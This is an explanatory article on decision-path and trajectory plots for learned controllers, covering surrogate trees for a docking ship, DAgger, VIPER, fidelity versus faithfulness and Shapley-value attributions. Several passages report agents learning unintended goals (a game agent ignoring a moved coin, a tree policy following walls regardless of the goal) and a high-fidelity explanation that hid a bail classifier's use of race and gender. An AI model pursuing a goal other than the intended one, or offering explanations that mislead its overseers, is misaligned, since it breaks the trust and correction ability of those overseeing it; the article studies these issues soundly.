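# Decision-path and trajectory plots for learned controllers: how they are built and what they show about behaviour

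## What is a learned controller, and what would it mean to explain one of its actions?

A learned controller is a function that turns measurements of a situation into an action, and it is produced by training rather than from rules written by an engineer. Researchers have trained controllers to play Atari games from the screen, handle objects with a robotic hand and dock ships. Most are neural networks, and nobody can tell just by looking at a network why it produced one action rather than another.

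Decision-path and trajectory plots are two attempts to fill that gap. To make a decision-path plot, a researcher fits a decision tree that imitates the network, then draws the sequence of tests the tree applies to one situation, often with a score for each measurement. A trajectory plot shows measurements, actions and scores over a whole run. Both belong to the field of explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in this field.

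### A ship that docks itself

Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, studied a controller that brings a vessel to its berth from up to 400 metres away in a simulated Trondheim harbour. The vessel has one tunnel thruster at the bow and two swivelling thrusters at the stern.

At every time step the controller receives nine numbers. Two give the berth's position relative to the ship, one gives the heading error, and three give the ship's forward, sideways and turning speeds. Two more give the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, and the last is a yes-or-no flag for whether the ship has touched anything. These numbers are the state, and each is a state feature. The controller returns an action, which consists of five numbers: a force for each stern thruster (between −70 and 100 kilonewtons), an angle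 for each (between −90 and 90 degrees), and a force for the bow thruster (between −50 and 50). The simulator then moves the ship, which produces the next state, and the cycle repeats for at most 2,500 steps. The sequence of states and actions in one run is a trajectory, or episode. The controller is technically called a policy, and many writers use "agent" for the controller and the vessel together.

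In reinforcement learning, the programmer writes a formula that gives each step a number, the reward, and training adjusts the controller towards higher totals without anyone specifying which thruster to fire. The ship's formula adds up to 2.5 per step for being close to the berth and, once the ship is near, up to 2.5 more for the right heading. Touching an obstacle subtracts 600 and ends the run. The berth is right beside the quay, which counts as an obstacle, so these penalties at first kept the ship away from the berth, and the designers added another term that rewards closing the distance.

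What training tries to raise is the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones discounted:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

For the ship, the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a collision 100 steps ahead lowers the return by about 220, and one 500 steps ahead by only about 4. Training took about 6 million steps.

The learned controller is a network with two hidden layers of 400 units each. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the nine features by nine weights, adds the results to a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. The second layer does the same with the 400 results of the first, and a last layer combines the second layer's results into five commands. That makes about 166,000 weights and constants. Anyone with the file can print them all, but a single weight has no meaning by itself, because its effect on the action depends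 on which of the 800 units are passing on a signal, and that changes from state to state. Someone could therefore work out a command by hand and still not know whether the obstacle had affected it.

### Trees, paths and surrogates

A decision tree is a much simpler function. It starts at the root with a test on one feature, such as whether the nearest obstacle is closer than 30 metres. The answer selects a branch, which leads to another test, and so on down to a leaf, which holds the output. The tests between root and leaf are the decision path of that state. In an invented example for the ship, the path might be that the obstacle is closer than 30 metres, the forward speed is above one metre per second and the berth is more than 50 metres away, so the stern thrusters are set to −40 kilonewtons. Gjærum and colleagues use linear model trees, whose leaves hold linear formulas instead of fixed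 outputs, so two states that reach the same leaf can still produce different commands.

Sometimes the decision tree is itself the controller. More often in this literature, it is a surrogate that a researcher fits to the network's recorded behaviour, while the network continues to steer. Saulières lists 34 works that build a readable surrogate of a policy, half of them with decision trees, and ten that train a tree as the controller from the start. The difference matters because a path through a tree that steers the ship is the computation that produced the command, while a path through a surrogate shows only how a different function produced a similar output.

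An explanation of one action in one state is local, and an explanation of the whole controller is global. An explanation can also cover a group of similar states. In a decision tree, the path to an action can serve as the local explanation and the full tree as the global one, but the full tree soon becomes too large to understand. The most accurate tree that Gjærum and colleagues built has 312 leaves, each with five formulas. A person can follow any single path in it, since none is longer than twelve tests, but the researchers concede that none of their trees is small enough to take in whole.

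### Dividing an output among the inputs

A decision path lists tests but doesn't show how much each feature contributed to the output. A feature attribution scores each feature's contribution under a stated definition of contribution. A common definition comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how to divide a payoff fairly among players who had earned it together. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, treat state features as the players and the controller's output as the payoff.

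Let F be the set of n features, and let v(C) be the output when only the features in the set C are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature i is revealed after the features in C. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before i. The sum is therefore the average change from revealing feature i, taken over all orders.

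An example with two features is enough to show how it works. Suppose one stern thruster's command depends on obstacle distance and forward speed as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Known features | Command (kN) |
|---|---|
| neither | 10 |
| distance only | −20 |
| speed only | 0 |
| both | −60 |

If distance comes first, it changes the command by −30, and speed then changes it by −40. If speed comes first, it changes the command by −10, and distance then changes it by −60. Averaging over the two orders gives −45 for distance and −25 for speed. These add up to −70, the difference between the command with both features known and the command with neither. Shapley values always have this property, called efficiency. Shapley proved that no other scheme combines it with three other conditions: features with equal effects get equal scores, a feature with no effect gets zero, and when one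 game is a weighted sum of others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Efficiency guarantees only that the scores add up, whatever v is, and the choice of v is the weak point. The ship's network needs all nine inputs, so its output "with speed unknown" has to be defined. Beechey and colleagues mainly average the controller's behaviour over the states it visits that share the known values. The main alternative draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones, so it evaluates the controller in impossible situations, such as a ship lying at its berth with the nearest obstacle 200 metres away.

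Their example of a car at a junction shows how much this matters. A road sign gives a direction (right) and a distance (10 miles). Car A follows the direction and picks at random without it. Car B turns right given either piece of information. Both cars always turn right when they see the whole sign, but the direction scores 0.5 and the distance 0 for car A, while each scores 0.25 for car B. The same action in the same state gets two different explanations only because the cars would have acted differently with less information.

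The example also shows that a feature can have a large score for an action and none for the return. The left and right routes to the destination are equally long, so the sign affects the turn but not the distance travelled.

### Same outputs, different reasons

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the controller it imitates. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) define it as one minus the average disagreement over the data. Faithfulness is stricter than fidelity. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use the term for how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind an output, and they distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. For a controller, a faithful explanation identifies what the output depends on.

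Even perfect fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an example in which two features always have equal values. The model outputs 1 when the second feature is at least zero, and the surrogate outputs 1 when the first feature is at least zero. They agree on every case that can occur, so fidelity is perfect, but the surrogate relies entirely on a feature that the model ignores. Similarly, if a ship always slows down near its berth, a tree that tests speed could match a network that responds to distance.

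Shapley values do not automatically identify which of two correlated features a controller uses. For a positive input, averaging over cases that occur gives each feature 0.25, whichever one the controller uses. Drawing the features independently gives 0.5 to the feature in use and 0 to the other, but this requires testing the controller on combinations that never occur.

This problem also matters in practice. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a bail classifier that used race and gender, and a high-fidelity explanation of it that mentioned neither. Legal experts who saw the explanation were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier than those who saw its actual rules.

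Recent measurements on language models support the same conclusion. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models on yes-or-no questions, deleting one sentence at a time to see which deletions changed the answer. Between pairs of models, the median agreement (the squared correlation, where 1 is perfect) was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions. Some of that gap arises because models get the same questions right. It narrows among questions with the same correct answer and reverses where both models answer correctly. The figures also do not carry over to surrogate trees, because these models were not fitted to imitate one another.

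Average agreement can also overstate how well a surrogate matches its target near the case being explained. In one experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), surrogates built to explain a single case agreed with their target markedly less near that case than across the wider neighbourhood.

Fidelity can be calculated with a formula, but faithfulness can only be tested indirectly, and the tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg think complete faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any simplification loses something, and would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given task and region of inputs. That seems the right standard for a 312-leaf tree that imitates a network with 166,000 parameters.

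### What "why did it do that?" can mean

Suppose the ship reverses its stern thrusters 40 metres from the quay, and an operator asks why. The operator may want to know, among other things, which inputs the command depended on. Paths and attributions address this question, but the answer depends on which alternative the operator has in mind. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) note in *BXRL*, drawing on philosophy and psychology, that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. The ship's speed may explain why the controller reversed the thrusters rather than coasting, while the position of the berth may explain why it reversed them rather than turning away. A Shapley value is calculated relative to the output with no features known, which is rarely the comparison the operator had in mind.

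The operator may instead want to know what the manoeuvre was for, meaning the outcome that training had associated with it. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that explanations based on inputs do not answer this question, and that in general the answer cannot be recovered after training. They consider controllers that choose the action with the highest estimated return. In their counterexample, two routes lead from the start to a reward of 2. The estimate at the start is 2 for either route, so one cannot tell from it which route it represents. They propose also recording, during training, the future states that went into each estimate.

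Running the simulator forward shows what will happen, which may differ from the forecast the controller learned in training, so it is no substitute for that forecast. One badly trained blackjack player in their experiments stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated the chance of going bust. The problem is worse for the ship's network, which outputs five thruster commands and no forecast.

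The question may also be about what training made the controller pursue. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. The agent had learned a goal different from the rewarded one, and nothing in the training levels could have shown the difference. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

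A readable controller can sometimes reveal a flaw before it causes a failure. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision tree trained to cross a small grid containing lava. The tests in the tree showed that it had learned to follow the wall and avoid the lava regardless of where the goal was, and it got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The tree was itself the controller, so this reading did not depend on how well a surrogate matched a network.

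In other cases the explanation may lie in the controller's training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then another, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked, and a plot of the present state does not show that earlier training.

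Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goals objectively, because the same behaviour fits many descriptions. A mouse heading for cheese may be after this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. This is a strong objection to confident claims about what a controller is "really" after, but a much weaker one to the coin experiment, where it is enough to observe that the agent runs past the coin.

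Research effort is very uneven across these questions. Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys and counted 105 papers on explaining single actions, 192 on explaining whole policies, and three on what an agent is optimising. That last question is open for the docking ship. Its controller trained in one simulated harbour, where the berth always lies beside the same quay, so successful runs there cannot show whether it steers for the berth or partly by the quay.

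## How is a tree made from a neural-network controller, and how closely does it match?

To build a surrogate tree, a researcher runs the network, records each state and the action it produced, and fits a tree that predicts the actions from the states. Training data is easy to collect because the network can label any number of states. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) ran each of its game-playing controllers for up to 1,000 episodes. For the docking ship, Gjærum and colleagues let the network steer from 1,000 starting points. They built trees on the runs from 800 of these, used another 50 to choose between trees, and kept the last 150 for testing.

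### Growing the tree

Most tree-fitting programs are greedy: at each step they choose the split that gives the largest immediate reduction in error. In an invented example, four records pair obstacle distances of 10, 20, 60 and 80 metres with thruster forces of −50, −30, 40 and 60 kilonewtons. A single leaf does best by outputting the average force, 5, which leaves a total squared error of 8,500. A split at 40 metres gives two leaves, with outputs of −40 and 50, and reduces the error to 400. A split at 15 or 70 metres would leave an error of about 4,470. The program therefore splits at 40 metres, then repeats the search within each half, trying every feature.

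Greedy programs miss splits that reduce the error only in combination. For example, the right command might be "forward" when the ship is left of the berth and pointing left, or right of it and pointing right, and "backward" otherwise. Splitting on position alone leaves an even mix of the two commands in both halves, and so does splitting on heading alone. With constant leaves, neither split lowers the error, so the program stops, although the two together would remove it. Finding the best possible tree is NP-complete and in practice far too slow for large data sets, so most researchers accept this weakness.

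Gjærum and colleagues grow their linear model trees in the same greedy way. Each leaf has five formulas, and the program fits their constants and their weights on the state features by ordinary least squares, using the records that reach that leaf. The formulas omit the collision flag, which matters only in training. Each leaf therefore has 45 weights and constants, or about 14,000 for the 312-leaf tree, compared with 166,000 parameters in the network.

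For each leaf that it might split, the program lays a grid of evenly spaced thresholds between the lowest and highest values of each feature. At each threshold it fits formulas to both halves and adds up their errors, then keeps the feature and threshold with the lowest sum. It then splits the leaf whose two halves would still have the largest combined error. A split is valid only if it lowers the overall error and leaves a minimum number of records on each side. The program stops when no valid split remains or the tree reaches a set number of leaves. Because the limit is on leaves, not depth, the tree can grow deep where steering is intricate, as near the berth, and stay shallow in open water. Small random shifts in the thresholds and in the choice of leaf produce a different tree on each run, so the researchers can grow several and keep the best.

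Their earlier trees depended heavily on which records were used to build them, so they had repeated the sampling and building ten times, adding data from regions that the tree fitted badly. The 2021 paper replaced this with ordered feature splitting, which tries splits first on the ship's position and heading relative to the berth, then on the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, and only then on the three speeds. The researchers chose this order to resemble the logic of a ship's guidance system, which is part of the reason tests on position sit near the root.

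The restriction cut the time to build a 50-leaf tree from 171 to 118 seconds. One might expect a narrower search to fit worse, but the ordered trees fitted much better with fewer leaves. These are the mean absolute errors on each command, as a percentage of its range:

| Command | 467 leaves, no ordering | 100 leaves, ordered | 312 leaves, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force, first stern thruster | 7.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
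| Force, second stern thruster | 5.3 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Angle, first stern thruster | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Angle, second stern thruster | 7.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Force, bow thruster | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Increasing the tree from 100 leaves to 312 lowers the errors by only about a fifth to a quarter. Gjærum and colleagues still conclude that accuracy alone should decide which tree to use, because even the 100-leaf tree is too large to understand as a whole.

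An average error of 2% can still include large errors. For the first stern thruster, the 312-leaf tree has a mean error of 3.6 kilonewtons and a standard deviation of 7.8, so the typical error is small and a few are large. Some large errors are harmless, because a thruster's angle makes no difference when it produces no force, and many combinations of the five commands push the ship in the same way. But small errors in several commands can add up to a very different total force. Gjærum and colleagues therefore also compared the total force and turning moment on the ship. The tree's curves followed the network's closely but sometimes jumped when the ship's state crossed from one leaf to another.

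### What changes when the tree steers

All of these errors come from runs in which the network was steering, which suits the tree's intended use. In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022; first presented at a 2021 conference), the network controls the vessel and the tree runs in parallel only to supply explanations, so the tree's errors never affect the ship's motion.

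If the tree takes over the thrusters, its first error puts the ship slightly off the network's usual route. The records cover that region less well, so the next error is likely to be larger and to carry the ship further off. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) bound this effect in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose the tree picks the wrong action with probability ε in states that the network visits, and the loss at each step is at most 1. Over a run of T steps, the tree's extra loss can then reach T²ε, because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can add to the loss at every step that remains. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, the extra loss can be as high as 10, whereas it would be about 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

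Their remedy, called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), collects data from the states the imitator itself reaches. In the first round, the original controller runs the system, as before. In every later round, the current imitator runs it, the original controller labels each state with the action it would have taken, and the researcher trains a new imitator on all the records gathered so far. After the last round, the researcher keeps the imitator that did best on validation runs. Labelling thousands of awkward situations would be laborious for a human expert, but a network does it instantly.

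The guarantee for DAgger is that some imitator in the series has a total cost J of at most

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

where π* is the original controller, ε_N is the error rate of the best single imitator over all the collected data, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the original controller takes over straight afterwards. If the controller can recover from any slip within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. If a slip can end the run, as a collision does, u can be as large as T and the square returns.

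Counting wrong actions makes sense for a game with three buttons, but not for a continuous action such as a thruster force, which an imitator will almost never reproduce exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that errors can build up much faster with continuous actions. In its examples, the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator trained only on recorded runs grows exponentially with the length of the run, even though the system by itself damps out disturbances. This theorem doesn't cover trees, because their output jumps at thresholds. A second theorem, which does cover them, shows that if the system can be unstable, no method that learns only from recorded runs can rule out exponential growth. These are worst cases, and the paper also proves that plain copying works when the expert's runs spread widely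 enough over the possible states and the expert keeps the system stable.

The ordered trees for the ship learned only from runs that the network steered. Gjærum and colleagues report that in a run close to the harbour limits, the network docked better than any of the trees. The gap in the data also matters when a tree is used only to explain the network, because an operator is most likely to want an explanation when the ship is somewhere unusual, where the tree has the least data. Gjærum writes in the thesis *Machine learning in robotics* that the explanations are only as valid as the tree is similar to the network.

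### VIPER and the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats every disagreement with the network as equally bad. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) shows that this can favour the worse of two imitators. Its example, with illustrative numbers added, is a corridor with the start in the middle. A trapdoor one step before the left end leads to a reward of 30, the left end itself gives nothing, and the right end gives 29.5. The best controller walks left and takes the trapdoor. An imitator that always goes left disagrees with it in only one state but misses the trapdoor and gets nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees at nearly every step and gets 29.5.

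Their method, VIPER, therefore weights each state by how much a mistake there could cost. It uses two quantities that many reinforcement learning methods estimate anyway. Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and following the network afterwards, and V(s) is the return from following the network throughout. The weight of a state is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the loss from taking the worst available action once. If the worst command costs 2 in open water and 600 beside the quay, a state beside the quay gets 300 times the weight. VIPER collects data as DAgger does, with the tree steering and the network labelling. Before fitting each new tree, it draws a fresh sample from all the records, with probabilities proportional to the weights, so that an ordinary tree-fitting program concentrates on the states that matter. Where the network supplies only action probabilities,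 VIPER uses their logarithms in place of Q.

Bastani and colleagues tried this on the Atari game Pong, using seven numbers to describe the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. After 80 rounds of ten games each, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) that reached the maximum score of 21, as the network did. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. On cart-pole, where the controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright, a tree with one test and two leaves was enough for a perfect score. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree reached 96% of the network's return but needed 9,757 nodes.

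Bastani and colleagues wanted trees because a program can check them exhaustively. Such a check can find failures that a perfect score does not rule out. In a simplified Pong, a 31-node tree matched the network's perfect average over 50 games, but the checker found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. The network did not fail from that position. They repaired the tree by adding one test at the root, and the checker confirmed that the new tree never loses.

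VIPER's weighting suits a tree that will be used as a controller, but it is less suitable for a tree meant to explain the network. In states where no action does much harm, the fitting program gives little weight to matching the network, so a path drawn for one of those states may describe a choice that the network would not have made.

### When agreement and performance part

*ReShap* offers a clear case of the two measures pointing in opposite directions. Qian and colleagues trained controllers for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with eight state features and four actions: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. They then fitted three kinds of surrogate to each controller. Besides a decision tree, they used logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action that comes out highest, and linear regression, which predicts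 the number of the action. For a controller trained with the DQN algorithm, which learns to estimate Q, the tree chose the same action in 78.0% of states and logistic regression in 73.0%. Yet the tree earned 45.6% of the controller's return, and logistic regression earned 198.4%. The returns for all three training algorithms, as a percentage of what the original controller earned, were as follows:

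| Training algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

Some of these percentages exaggerate the differences in return. Qian and colleagues describe the A2C and DQN controllers as the weaker ones, and when a return is small, even a small change is a large percentage of it. Linear regression fails because it treats the action numbers as quantities, so when the left engine (1) and the right engine (3) are about equally likely in a state, it predicts the main engine (2).

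In the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner, by contrast, the trees achieved between 98.9% and 102.7% of the DQN and PPO controllers' return. The A2C controllers in these games always took the same action, including in all 173,506 recorded states of Ms. Pac-Man. Any surrogate can match such a controller perfectly, so a perfect match is not evidence of the surrogate's quality.

Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That is reasonable if the surrogate will replace the controller, but fidelity seems more important for explaining the controller, since a surrogate that earns twice the return is evidently doing something the controller does not do. Agreement of 78% isn't reassuring either, because it means the surrogate chooses a different action in more than one state in five. The trees printed in *ReShap* stop at depth three for legibility,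 but the scores are for the full trees.

Green and Sheppard, in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, found a similar gap between fit and performance with trees that imitate the network's Q-values instead of its actions. They fit one tree per action, and the surrogate takes the action whose tree gives the highest estimate. On cart-pole, one set of trees had a median error of 1.13 in its estimates. That is about 1% of the value of a well-balanced pole, which is nearly 100 by a rough calculation from the game's rewards and discount factor. Yet the surrogate kept the pole up for only about 15 steps, compared with 21 for random actions and the full 500 for the network. Small errors in the estimates can reverse the order of two actions whose values are close.

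On Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, trees with median errors of 131 to 158 scored −200, the worst possible result and the same as random play. Trees with errors of 462 to 497 scored about −155, close to their network's −141. The two groups imitated different networks, whose estimates may differ in scale, so the errors are not strictly comparable. Green and Sheppard attribute the difference in the trees' scores to the networks, which played about equally well, though the second tolerated much more noise added to its estimates. They think the trees that imitated the less robust network steered into states that the network had never learned to handle. The same pattern appeared on cart-pole, and less consistently on a third task.

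A tree can earn a perfect return and still behave visibly differently from the network it was fitted to. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, fitted a tree of depth seven to a network that balances a pole on a cart by applying a force between −3 and 3 to the cart. They added random noise to the network's actions while recording, so the data included recoveries from near-falls. They also gave the tree an extra feature that combines the pole's angle with its angular velocity, because a tree that tests one feature at a time needs many small steps to approximate a diagonal boundary. The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes.

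The network had kept the pole up with small, smooth corrections, but the tree switched rapidly between pushing one way and pushing the other. Each leaf holds a constant force, so a tree of depth seven can output at most 128 different forces. When the pole tips past a threshold, the tree applies a fixed push, which carries the pole back across the threshold and triggers a fixed push the other way. The reward was one point for every step the pole stayed up, so it did not penalize the switching. On a real machine, the switching could cause serious wear, and Al-Tamari and Kadour suggest smoothing the tree's output with a filter. The ship's trees had linear leaves, which let the command vary within a region, but the command still jumped at the borders between leaves.

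### Trees without a network to imitate

These mismatches disappear if the tree is the controller from the start, but such a tree is hard to train. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight slightly in whatever direction improves the result. This method suits trees poorly because moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing unless a recorded state switches branches.

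*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with a method called SYMPOL. The tree chooses actions by applying ordinary yes-or-no tests to single features. When the program calculates how to adjust the tree, it treats each test as a smooth S-shaped curve, which has a usable slope. A change near the root can redirect a large share of states at once and disrupt everything learned below it, so SYMPOL gathers more experience between updates as training goes on. A neural network estimates returns during training but is not used to choose actions afterwards.

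SYMPOL's trees average about 50 nodes, and in most of the test environments they performed about as well as neural networks. The lava-crossing tree in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* came from this line of work. Marton and colleagues also show a pendulum task on which a tree fitted to an already trained network performed far worse than the network. They report similar drops in performance for "soft" trees, which blend several features and branches during training and must be converted into ordinary trees to be readable. The near-perfect Atari trees in *ReShap* show that such drops are not inevitable. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) suggests that a fitted tree performs poorly when no tree can approximate the network well.

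There are other ways to obtain such a tree. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) starts from a single leaf that gives every action equal probability, refines it with ordinary tree-fitting rules on batches of experience, and then rounds each leaf to one action. *SPOT* (2025) uses branch-and-bound, a search that discards groups of candidates shown to be no better than the best found so far. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but still not the best available for their size.

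None of these methods explains a network that is already in service. A tree trained directly is a second controller, which needs its own testing. Gjærum and colleagues mention an intermediate option for the ship, which is to let a fitted tree take over the steering if it ever docks as well as the network. The tree's explanations would then be correct by construction.

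## How is a decision path drawn with feature attributions along it?

The simplest path plot shows the surrogate tree with one state's route coloured. Qian and colleagues draw one for Ms. Pac-Man, with the route in red. An image-processing network first reduces the screen to 16 numbers, labelled F1 to F16, and the tree tests those. In their example, F13 is 6.81, above the root's threshold of 0.81, so the state takes the right-hand branch. F7 is 0, below the next threshold of 1.97, and F11 is 11.71, below 20.08, so the state goes left twice and reaches a leaf marked "action 7".

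Each box in the drawing also shows the number of training records that reached it and the most common action among them. In the example, 76,141 records passed the same three tests and reached the leaf, and the controller took action 7 in 99.7% of them. This percentage measures how often the controller chose action 7 across those recorded states, so the controller may still have been close to choosing another action in this particular state. Qian and colleagues had a language model write a description of the path, which wrongly treats the percentage as the agent's certainty.

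The description goes on to explain the action by noting that F13 was above its threshold and the other two features were below theirs, which only repeats the tests. It could hardly do more, because nobody knows what F13 measures, and Qian and colleagues list this as a limitation. Their path for LunarLander is much easier to read, since its features are physical quantities. The craft is falling at 0.58 in the game's units, faster than the root's threshold of 0.05. Its turning rate is below 0.02 and it is falling faster than 0.1, so the tree fires the main engine. (Falling faster than 0.1 implies falling faster than 0.05, so the first test is redundant here.)

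The printed trees are cut to depth three, so the red route may be only the start of the path through the full tree. In 242 of the records at the Ms. Pac-Man leaf, the controller took some other action, and the full tree probably separates these records with further tests that the plot leaves out. Those tests would rarely change the action at this leaf because there are so few exceptions, but they easily could at a leaf where the recorded actions vary more.

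Features can be given recognisable names, at least in simple games. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (Sieusahai and Guzdial, 2021) describes the screen by its sprites, the figures that move around in a game. Its program treats the most common colour as background, groups adjoining pixels of the same colour into sprites, and records each sprite's position and speed. In Breakout, a tree fitted to these features predicted the network's action 92% of the time, or 86% when the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random. A path through the tree can therefore be described in terms of the ball and the paddle. The network still works from pixels, though, so the tree doesn't show whether the network represents a ball at all.

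A path plot can also run live. Al-Tamari and Kadour built a dashboard for their pole-balancing tree that shows the simulation beside the tests that currently apply, along with a monitor of the pole's oscillation. The tree is at most seven tests deep, so a viewer never has to read more than seven lines. The dashboard also displays the tree's "pole urgency" feature, which combines angle and angular velocity, so a test on it cannot show which of the two mattered.

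### Scoring each test by the change in the mean

None of these plots shows how much each test contributed to the output. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, knew of only one earlier scoring method designed for trees, an unpublished one by Saabas. It needs the mean output at every node, taken over the training records that pass through that node. Each test on the path gets the change in the mean between its own node and the next one down. If m₀ is the mean at the root and mⱼ the mean after the j-th test, the score of feature i is

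$$\phi_i = \sum_{j \in T_i} (m_j - m_{j-1})$$

where Tᵢ is the set of tests on the path that use feature i. The intermediate means cancel, so the scores add up to the difference between the tree's output for this state and its mean output.

Take a controller that brakes with a force of 80 kilonewtons if an obstacle is near and closing fast, and otherwise doesn't brake at all. The four combinations of near or far and fast or slow are equally common, so the mean force is 20. (Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, use the same numbers for a disease risk that depends on fever and cough.)

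Suppose the tree tests "near" first, and the obstacle is both near and closing fast. Half of the near cases are also fast, so the mean output rises from 20 to 40 and "near" gets a score of 20. After the second test the output is 80, so "fast" gets 40. A tree that tests "fast" first has the same means along its path, but it gives "fast" 20 and "near" 40.

The two trees brake in exactly the same situations, and both conditions are necessary, so there is no good reason to credit one more than the other. Either test at the root leaves the same squared error, so a greedy tree-fitting program picks one by an arbitrary tie-break, which determines which feature appears twice as important.

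The distortion grows on longer paths. If braking required five independent conditions, each true half the time, the scores from root to leaf would be 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 40. *Explainable AI for Trees* points out that low scores near the root are especially awkward because greedy splitting chose those features first, so they are probably the most important. For the docking ship, Gjærum and colleagues made the program try splits on position before splits on speed, so path scores from that tree would partly reflect the researchers' ordering. Averaging over a huge number of random trees would remove the bias, at least for yes-or-no features, but a surrogate is usually a single tree.

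A feature's score can even fall when the controller relies on it more. Suppose the controller now adds 10 kilonewtons whenever the obstacle is closing fast. The force is 90 for near and fast, 10 for far and fast, and 0 otherwise, with a mean of 25. Closing speed now matters more, and a greedy program tests it first because that leaves a squared error of 3,200, compared with 4,100 for testing distance first. The mean rises from 25 to 50 after "fast" and to 90 after "near", so "fast" scores 25, down from 40 in the original tree, which had "near" at the root.

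Lundberg and colleagues call a scoring method consistent if a feature's score never falls when the model changes to rely more on that feature. Path scores are not consistent, so they are unreliable for comparing features or two versions of a controller. They are quick to compute, and SHAP, a widely used Python package for Shapley values, has offered them as a fast approximation. According to its documentation, they put too much weight on the lower splits.

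### Shapley values and TreeSHAP

Path scores are calculated by revealing features in the order the tree tests them, whereas Shapley values average each feature's contribution over all possible orders. In the original braking example, the expected force is 40 if only "near" or only "fast" is known. Each feature therefore adds 20 when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 30.

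A tree that tests "near" first can still give the expected force when only the closing speed is known. The program cannot evaluate the test at the root, so it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training records. The far branch gives 0, and the near branch leads to the speed test, which gives 80. Each branch has a weight of one half, so the expected force is 40. Reversing the order of the tests gives the same expected forces, so both features have a Shapley value of 30 in either tree.

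| Controller and tree | Path score, "near" | Path score, "fast" | Shapley value, "near" | Shapley value, "fast" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, "near" tested first | 20 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Original, "fast" tested first | 40 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Extra 10 kN when fast, "fast" tested first | 40 | 25 | 30 | 35 |

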